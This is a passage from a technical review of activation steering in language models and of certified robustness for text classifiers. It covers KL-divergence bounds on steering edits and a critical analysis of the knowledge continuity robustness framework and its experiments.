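Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, solved the same problem for edits of any size at the last layer. Their method, dual steering, adds a multiple of β to the mean row w̄ instead of to h, then finds the h that produces the new mean. They proved that the edit with the smallest KL(p‖p′) for a given probe score, if such an edit exists, has this form. In the toy example, dual steering moves h to (1.157, 0.6), with a divergence of 0.0054. In a test on the language model Gemma-3-4B, it moved probability directly from verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains", while ordinary steering also gave substantial probability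 to unrelated words such as "to" along the way.

Most steering happens at earlier layers, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extended the idea to them. Let D be the Jacobian of the map from the edited layer to the last hidden representation. An edit e at the earlier layer moves the last representation by approximately De, so its second-order cost is

½ eᵀ G e, where G = DᵀFD.

At that layer, the probe's direction becomes q = Dᵀβ, and the edit that moves the probe's score by ρ while changing the output least is ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q). The formula assumes that the edit is small enough for both approximations to hold. G is nearly singular in practice, so the method adds a small multiple of the identity to G before inverting. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, G had an effective rank of only about 18 in a 768-dimensional space, so the output is sensitive to edits in relatively few directions.

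Wang and colleagues changed verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", in 30 small steps. They compared methods at the same probability of the target form and measured the KL divergence over all tokens outside the verb pairs. On GPT-2 Small, the five existing methods had higher divergences than the new method in the same cases, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the factors were 1.8 to 3.6 at the early and middle layers. To isolate the effect of G, they replaced it with the identity matrix, which raised the divergence by median factors of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama and 2.45 on Qwen. This increase was not significant at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models.

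The theory does not fully explain these gains, because it is about minimizing the total divergence, while the experiments measure only the part outside the verb pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that this part dominates when the verb tokens have little probability, and say this was the case in their tests. But they kept only contexts in which the three most likely tokens were all from the verb pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. The divergence among the remaining tokens therefore has a weight of at most 0.3 in the total. The gains are still evidence that the method works on verb forms, but it needs to be tested separately on other concepts.

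### Penalizing edits at the last layer

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a separate vector u at each token position, just before W. No attention layer follows, so an edit affects later tokens only through the words that the model writes. They prove two bounds for one token:

‖p′ − p‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖u‖ and KL(p′‖p) ≤ ½ ‖Wu‖².

Both bounds use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax. The sharper constant of ½ halves them, so the basic bound becomes ½‖W‖‖u‖ and the KL bound becomes ¼‖Wu‖².

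The method uses the second-order term ½uᵀFu as a penalty, with F averaged over text from the unsteered model. It samples several responses at a time, scores them with a separate reward model, and adjusts the vectors to raise the score minus the penalty. The table shows a test with 100 prompts on LFM2.5-1.2B, a small language model. The reward is the score of the best response found, and the KL column is the sum of the divergences at all tokens of a response.

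| Method | Reward | Length of all edits together | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | none | none |

The length of an edit predicts its effect poorly here. AISP's edits were more than five times as long as those made without a penalty, but they produced less than twice the KL divergence. The general bound based on length is also far too loose. For ¼‖W‖²‖u‖² to be as low as the measured 47.5, the spectral norm of W would have to be about 0.04, and that norm is at least the length of W's longest row.

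The test doesn't show that the Fisher penalty gives the best trade-off between reward and divergence. Penalizing length produced a much smaller divergence, and the table has only one setting for each penalty. The same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so part of the gain may come from exploiting its errors. Across seven combinations of model and task, including programming problems scored by running tests, the method had the highest average reward in six.

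### Small edits and large edits

The second-order estimate is more accurate than the worst-case bound for small edits, but only the bound is safe for large ones. The table shows the toy edit (−0.2, 0.2) scaled by different factors.

| Factor | Exact KL(p‖p′) | Second-order estimate | Bound ¼‖W(h′ − h)‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00057 | 0.00056 | 0.00080 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
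| 20 | 10.7 | 22.4 | 32.0 |

The estimate and the bound both grow with the square of the edit's length, but the exact divergence eventually grows only in proportion to the length. The divergence also never exceeds R, the range of the logit changes. In the last row R is 16, which is a tighter limit than the bound of 32.

The estimate is most misleading when the model is confident. Suppose one of two classes has a probability of 0.001, and an edit raises its logit by 10 relative to the other. The estimate is only 0.05, because the variance of the logit change is small when the class starts with so little probability. But the edit makes that class the more likely one, and the exact divergence is 3.13. The worst-case bound is 12.5, which is loose but valid.

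*The cost of useful natural gradient updates* (Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome, 2026) gives a more extreme example. The paper studies training updates, but the mathematics is the same because each update shifts the logits along a fixed direction. Its example is a softmax distribution over four outcomes, three of which have probabilities of at most a few in a billion. For a target divergence of 0.1, the second-order formula gave a step that was over 450 times too long and had an actual divergence of about 8,600.

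A poor estimate of the size of the divergence can still give a good direction. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the edits were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which their theory guarantees an accurate estimate. Even so, the median cosine similarity between their direction and the one that minimized the exact divergence was at least 0.997.

One can therefore use the estimate to choose a direction and the measured divergence to choose the strength. Measuring the divergence for a known context takes only one run with the edit and one without. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, adjusts each vector's strength until its average divergence on a set of neutral prompts reaches a chosen level. This makes comparisons fairer than giving every vector the same length, but the average may differ on other prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found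 a similar problem with updates to the last layer of classifiers. When they stopped at the point where the divergence measured on a sample reached a budget of 0.01, about half the updates met their criteria, which included staying within the budget on the whole population. Leaving a 10% margin raised the share above 93%.

### From one token to a whole answer

For a whole answer, the KL divergences at the individual tokens add up. If P and Q are two models' distributions over complete answers, then

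KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[KL(P_t‖Q_t)],

where P_t and Q_t are their distributions for token t given the text so far, and the expectation is over text written by P. The formula follows from the fact that the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. It already accounts for the way one changed word alters what follows.

A small limit per token can therefore allow a large change overall. Before steering, the 7B model of Azizi and colleagues wrote 3,984 tokens on average, so the divergence for a whole answer could be about 4 even if every token met the limit of 0.001. A divergence of 4 can lower an outcome's probability from nearly 100% to about 2%, so the limit is compatible with reasoning that becomes 61% shorter.

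Entesari and colleagues measured KL(p′‖p) at each token, where p′ is the steered distribution, but used text from the unsteered model. Their total of 47.5 is therefore not the divergence between whole answers, which would require text from the steered model. They acknowledge this and prove that, for small edits and a fixed number of tokens, the gradient of their penalty is close to that of the whole-answer divergence. The worst-case bound, ¼‖Wu‖², avoids the problem because it does not depend on the text. If the vectors are fixed in advance, summing it over all positions bounds the whole-answer divergence in both directions.

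We can also limit the change in the probability of any event, such as the answer containing a particular claim, by adding up the largest possible change at each token. Entesari and colleagues do this with Euclidean bounds, which introduces a factor of the square root of the vocabulary size, about 358 for Llama-3.2. Using the range of the logit changes, R, avoids this factor, because no event's probability can change by more than R/4 at one token. If every logit moves by at most 0.1, R is at most 0.2, so the limit is 0.05 per token and reaches 1 after 20 tokens.

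Adding up the per-token KL divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality gives a better bound than applying it to each token and adding the results. By Pinsker's inequality, steering can change the probability of any event by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the total divergence. If each token contributes at most 0.005, the bound after T tokens is 0.05√T. This is 0.5 after 100 tokens and reaches 1, where it no longer rules anything out, after 400.

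## Measuring robustness in representation space when inputs have no natural distance

A steering vector or a change to an image's pixels has a length, but a change to a text has none until someone chooses how to measure it. One could count the edited characters or measure how far the edit moves a hidden representation. Knowledge continuity, a definition of robustness presented at NeurIPS 2024, is based on the second measure.

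### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Luo and colleagues point out that it satisfies the axioms of a distance, so we can use it to define a Lipschitz constant. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher calculated such a constant for convolutional text classifiers in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025). Their certificate uses weight differences, as for images, but L_h is now the furthest that h can move per edit. If the layers below the toy classifier moved h by at most 0.2 per edit, its radius of 0.424 would cover any two edits.

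L_h is again a product with one factor per layer. The first layer turns each character into a vector. Its factor is the greatest length of any of these vectors or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger, because an insertion adds a vector and a replacement exchanges one vector for another. For later layers, the method uses the ERP distance, which can compare sequences with different numbers of vectors. It pairs vectors from the two sequences to minimize the sum of the distances within pairs and the lengths of the unpaired vectors. Finally, the network adds up the vectors at all positions, so h has the same dimension for every text.

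On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, the method certified 38.8% of test articles as correctly classified after any single edit, and 13.9% after any two. It needs only one run of the network per text and was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. But it works only for convolutional classifiers, not transformers.

*CERT-ED* (2024) adapts randomised smoothing to text edits, so it treats the classifier as a black box. It makes many shortened copies of a text by deleting each token at random with probability q, then takes a vote over the classifier's outputs. If someone replaces r tokens, the shortened copies of the original and altered texts are identical whenever all r are deleted, which happens with probability qʳ. No class's share of the votes can therefore change by more than 1 − qʳ. With q = 0.9, a prediction is safe against one replacement if its lead in vote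 share is more than 0.2, and against five if its lead is more than 0.82.

Edit distance does not measure differences in meaning. Changing "I am happy" to "I am sad" takes four edits, while a faithful paraphrase can take dozens. The first change reverses the sentiment but keeps the sentence structure, as Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) observe in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, so whether it should alter the label depends on the task. They conclude that no single distance between texts suits every task, and instead measure distance between the network's hidden representations.

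### The definition of knowledge continuity

Let h_k(x) be the representation of input x at a chosen layer k, d a distance at that layer, and ℓ(x, y) the model's loss on x when the correct label is y. The volatility of an example is

σ_k(x, y) = average over (x′, y′) of |ℓ(x, y) − ℓ(x′, y′)| / d(h_k(x), h_k(x′)),

where (x′, y′) is another example drawn from the data. The average leaves out pairs with identical outputs, which avoids division by zero. A model is ε-knowledge continuous at layer k if the average volatility over the data is below ε. In words, examples that are close together at layer k should usually have similar losses.

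A Lipschitz condition limits the change in output, whereas knowledge continuity limits the difference in loss, which also depends on the labels. In the three-class toy example, the two points near the tie, (0.71, 0.69) and (0.69, 0.71), are 0.028 apart. If both examples belong to class 1, their losses differ by 0.04, and the ratio of loss difference to distance is 1.41. If the first belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2, the correct class has a probability of 0.495 at both points. Both losses are then −ln 0.495, or 0.70, so the ratio is zero even though the predicted class changes, correctly, from 1 to 2.

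Averaging also makes the condition much weaker. If one pair in a hundred has a ratio of 50 and the rest have a ratio of 0.5, the Lipschitz constant for the loss is at least 50, but the average is about 1. Sun and colleagues argue that text requires this weaker condition, because much of the hidden space is "dead space" that no input reaches, and some inputs, such as random strings in a sentiment task, have no correct label.

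An example can have low volatility because losses change slowly around it or because no other data lie nearby. In the second case, we learn little from the low value about what happens if someone alters the text.

### The certificate and a gap in its proof

The certification theorem concerns a reference set A that contains a share P(A) > 0 of the data. It assumes that no two hidden representations are as far as B apart. Call an example bad if its loss differs from the losses of the other data by more than η on average. In the explicit form that Sun and colleagues derive in their appendix, the share of bad examples among those within δ of A is at most

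εδ / ( η (1 − exp(−(2/B²)(δ − B √(½ ln(2/P(A))))²)) ).

The promised guarantee is probabilistic. It would limit how often a nearby example drawn from the data has a very different loss, but it would not bound the change in loss at every nearby point.

The proof does not establish this for small distances. It uses a concentration inequality to bound the share of data farther than δ from A, and that inequality applies only if δ exceeds B√(½ ln(2/P(A))). This threshold is at least 0.59B, more than half the upper bound on the width of the space. The proof also wrongly assumes that an example within δ of its nearest neighbour in A is within δ of every member of A.

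A small example shows that the stated bound can fail. Suppose 10% of the data (group A) sit at one point with zero loss, 1% sit 0.005 away with a loss of 1, and the remaining 89% sit at a distance of 1 from both with zero loss. The average volatility is then about 0.42. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.5, the theorem limits the share of bad examples near A to 0.9%, but the true share is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

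A simpler statement does hold. If two examples are less than δ apart and their losses differ by more than η, the ratio of their loss difference to their distance is above η/δ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing such a pair at random is at most εδ/η. In the example, this bound is 0.84%, and the true probability is 0.2%. The bound is weak because random pairs are rarely close in a high-dimensional space. If only 1% of pairs are within δ of each other, a 5% bound on the probability of drawing a close pair with different losses is uninformative, because that probability is already at most 1%.

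Sun and colleagues also wrote a program that uses the theorem to certify a trained model, and found that GPT-2 had higher certified robustness after training with their regulariser. The program uses the same formula, so its certificates have the same gap. It also divides the spread of its bootstrap estimates (recalculations on resampled data) by the square root of their number, so more resampling narrows the confidence interval without adding data. Sun and colleagues caution that a radius in hidden space may not be directly informative for text, because it is hard to tell which texts lie within it.

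### Expressiveness and the link to Lipschitz continuity

A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot fit a function that jumps. Sun and colleagues prove that knowledge continuity imposes no such limit, since any family of models that can approximate every function can do so with ε as small as we like. The proof sets the distance between any two different inputs to 1. The volatility is then the average difference in loss, which must be small if the average loss is small. They acknowledge that such distances make robustness trivial.

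Their second result covers ordinary distances, but only for continuous functions on a bounded, closed space, and it requires the average of 1/d over pairs of inputs to be finite. This average is finite for points spread evenly over a square but not for points spread evenly along a line. The result also guarantees only that ε is finite, and ε may grow as the approximation improves. They conjecture that the general result fails for distances of finite dimension.

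Two further propositions relate knowledge continuity to Lipschitz continuity. In one direction, suppose that the layers up to k have Lipschitz constants K_1 to K_k, and that for a fixed label the output changes by at most η times the change in loss. The claimed upper bound on the average ratio of output change to input change is then εη times the product of the K's. This limits only an average. The argument works for pairs with the same label, but the bound cannot hold for pairs with different labels, because a perfect classifier has zero loss everywhere, and so zero volatility, while its output still changes between classes.

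Conversely, a Lipschitz network with a Lipschitz loss is supposed to be knowledge continuous. This requires that the layers not bring inputs too close together, but the stated assumption only prevents them from pushing inputs too far apart. If one layer shrinks some direction a hundredfold and the next restores it, the network's Lipschitz constant can stay at 1 while the ratio at the hidden layer reaches 100. The labels must also vary smoothly with the input, since they affect the loss.

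### Experiments on text classifiers

Sun and colleagues first tested whether volatility predicts vulnerability. They fine-tuned seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 families to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They then attacked the models with TextFooler, which replaces words with close synonyms until the prediction changes. Volatility averaged over all layers explained 35% of the variation in the number of successful attacks. With seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in six, though Sun and colleagues call it strong. Volatility, model size and model type together explained 48% of the variation, compared with 28% for size and type alone. Volatility in the later layers predicted attack success best, even though it was mostly low there.

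The regulariser adds λ times an estimate of volatility to the training loss. For each batch, it picks a layer at random, calculates the ratio of loss difference to hidden distance for every pair of examples, and averages the ratios. Unlike adversarial training, it requires no search for harmful inputs. Training with it was up to twice as fast as training on TextFooler's examples and three times as fast as ALUM, a method that perturbs the text's embeddings during training. A pair with nearly identical hidden representations could make the ratio very large, and the settings published with one trained model, *Knowledge Continuity Regularized Network*, include a constant of 0.01 in the denominator for numerical stability.

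The table gives accuracy on IMDB, with and without attacks. BERT-Attack is a second word-replacement attack.

| Model | Training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 93.6% | 47.9% | 45.2% |
| BERT | TextFooler examples | 93.3% | 69.2% | 62.5% |
| BERT | Regulariser | 94.8% | 75.1% | 84.9% |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-2 | TextFooler examples | 92.0% | 64.5% | 51.3% |
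| GPT-2 | Regulariser | 94.9% | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| T5 | Ordinary | 93.7% | 53.9% | 39.3% |
| T5 | TextFooler examples | 96.8% | 77.8% | 60.6% |
| T5 | Regulariser | 94.9% | 89.3% | 91.3% |

The regulariser gave all three models their highest accuracy under both attacks, higher than with ALUM, without lowering ordinary accuracy. Increasing λ by factors of ten made little further difference to accuracy with or without attacks. The choice of layers mattered more. When training favoured the early layers, BERT's ordinary accuracy fell to 87.0% and its accuracy under TextFooler to 68.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that distances in the early layers mostly reflect the wording, which has little to do with the label.

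These gains are large, but the attacks were fairly weak. Each could query the model only 300 times per review. TextFooler starts by removing each word in turn to see which ones matter, so a long review can use up most of those queries before the attack replaces any words. Both attacks also rely on changes in the model's confidence, which a penalty on loss differences might hide without making the model more robust. An attack designed with the regulariser in mind would help settle this. The regularised models also trained for 50 epochs and the ordinary ones for 20, so longer training may explain some of the gains.

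The gains were much smaller on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool language models. Accuracy rose in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, but by less than five points in seven of them. The exception was BERT on the hardest set, where it had scored 33.8% with ordinary training, about the same as guessing. On handwritten digits, the regulariser improved or stabilised the accuracy of three image classifiers under two gradient-based attacks.

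### When a harmful change is a large hidden change

The main difficulty is that a model can satisfy knowledge continuity if its hidden representation moves a long way whenever its prediction fails. Suppose a typing error raises the loss from 0.1 to 3.1, which lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to under 5%, and moves the hidden state by 30. The ratio of loss change to hidden-state movement is 0.1. A paraphrase that raises the loss by 0.1 and moves the hidden state by 1 has the same ratio, so both are equally acceptable under knowledge continuity. A certificate with a radius of 5 would not cover the typing error.

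Rescaling the weights can also make hidden distances ten times larger, and so ε ten times smaller, without changing any prediction. Penalizing the ratio therefore favors longer hidden vectors as well as smoother losses, unless normalization fixes the vectors' length.

A perfect score on the data may not protect a classifier against an attack, because the attacker's inputs may have almost no weight in the average. If a model classifies every example in the distribution correctly, the loss that counts errors is zero on all of them, and so is the volatility. Yet the image classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled in 2013 were highly accurate on natural inputs and still failed on inputs very close to them.

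Sun and colleagues accept much of this. They regard the dependence on the chosen layer and distance as useful because it lets the framework express both strong and weak notions of robustness, and a developer who knows how an attacker works can choose the layer accordingly. They also state that the guarantee does not cover attacks from outside the data distribution. Their experiments suggest that the chosen layers were adequate for two kinds of word replacement, but this evidence is limited to those attacks and is not a guarantee. A guarantee for the text itself would also have to limit how far each edit can move the hidden state, which requires a distance between texts, as in the work of Abad Rocamora and colleagues.

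Later evidence casts doubt on whether hidden distances follow meaning closely. Liu and Chu found that typing errors usually moved a language model's hidden state further than paraphrases did, so a limit on loss that scales with hidden distance allows larger increases for typing errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested models on statements with artificial changes in form and found that the models' internal representations of truth depend on how closely a statement superficially resembles the training data. A true statement in an unusual form may therefore be far from the same statement in a familiar form.

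No one appears to have independently tested or extended knowledge continuity. The first author's next paper on robustness, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), ranks the connections between a model's components by how much they matter for a task, then checks whether the ranking stays the same across variants of the task. For addition in the language model Gemma-2-2B, the rankings differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This method needs no distance between inputs or hidden states, but researchers must still decide which tasks count as variants of each other, and it doesn't bound how far the output can move.
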